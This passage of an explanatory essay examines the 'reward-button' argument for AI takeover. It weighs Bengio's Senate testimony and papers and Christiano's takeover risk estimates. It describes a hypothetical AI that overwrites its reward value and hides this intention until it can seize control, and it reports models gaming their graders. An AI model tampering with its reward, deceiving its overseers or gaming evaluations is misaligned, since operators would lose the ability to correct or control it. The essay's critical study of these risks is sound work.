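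In December 2023, Bengio presented the reward-button argument to a US Senate forum. *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) calls it "a distinct possibility" that an advanced system adopts reward as its goal and takes control from its operators. Two sentences later, he writes that, according to theoretical results, this happens to any sufficiently capable AI trained with rewards. The second statement is too strong because it leaves out the conditions, as many headlines did in 2022. The formal results concern agents that already aim at reward, and the 2022 paper's conclusion depends on its six assumptions.

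He recommended to the Senate that developers prove their systems safe before fully training and deploying them, and that regulators have an off switch. He didn't ask for a ban on long-term planners. His recommendations fit with the *Science* article he co-wrote four months later, because a developer who can't test an agent safely will struggle to prove that it is safe.

The argument appears most prominently in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which repeatedly cites the 2022 paper. It reuses the example of the bear, now a cub that performs tricks for fish and grows into a grizzly that can take the fish from its trainer's hands. For an AI, the equivalent of the fish is a number in computer memory. An AI that understood its own training could work out that every past success had ended with a high value in that memory, and conclude that writing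 a high value there directly would be enough. It would then have reason to hide this intention until it had a workable plan for taking over.

Bengio and colleagues call tampering "uniquely rational" for an agent that takes reward maximization seriously. Their claim depends mostly on that condition. They also state that a trained agent keeps trying to maximize the rewards it expects even when no more rewards arrive, which Turner disputes. They describe the 2022 paper's assumptions as "mild", though Cohen himself thought that one of them probably fails for agents that know only chess.

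Still, most of their case doesn't depend on this argument. They discuss badly specified goals, wrongly learned goals, harmful traits picked up from human text, and people who release dangerous AI on purpose. They also appeal to the precautionary principle, which calls for caution when a possible harm is extreme and nobody knows how likely it is, so they don't need Cohen's 39 percent. Their alternative is a "Scientist AI" that explains data and estimates probabilities but pursues no goals in the world, so if it worked as intended, it would have no future reward to protect.

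Other work that Bengio led depends less on the argument. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) emphasizes that a reward may fail to capture what developers want, which can cause harm even if the system never touches its reward channel. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Bengio chaired, says "some experts" believe that sufficiently capable AI may be hard to control. It covers both passive loss of control and systems that actively undermine people. The reward-button argument gives one reason a system might actively undermine people, but the report's concern doesn't depend on it.

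*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) similarly treats reward hacking as one of several worrying properties, which also include power-seeking and awareness of being in training.

### Christiano's warning

The most prominent recent warning about AI takeover comes from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of language models from human feedback and joined OpenAI's board in 2026. He opened that November's Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto, by claiming that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

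According to Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores, not for really helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. This is close to the first step of the reward-button argument, since a model that cares about its score may not care about the task. But Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. Those goals don't have to include reward, and the systems don't have to run Cohen's test with the sheet of paper.

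*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports Christiano's estimate of about 10 percent for the next year. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he puts the chance that AI able to overthrow a government could exist within a year, without a slowdown, at one in three. If the two figures describe the same year, they imply roughly a 30 percent chance that such systems would take over once they could. Neither figure is directly comparable with Cohen's 39 percent, which has no deadline and covers one kind of agent.

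Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no current method has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control. He wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. This pause would slow everyone down for a while, whereas the *Science* article would ban one kind of agent no matter how well its developers guarded it.
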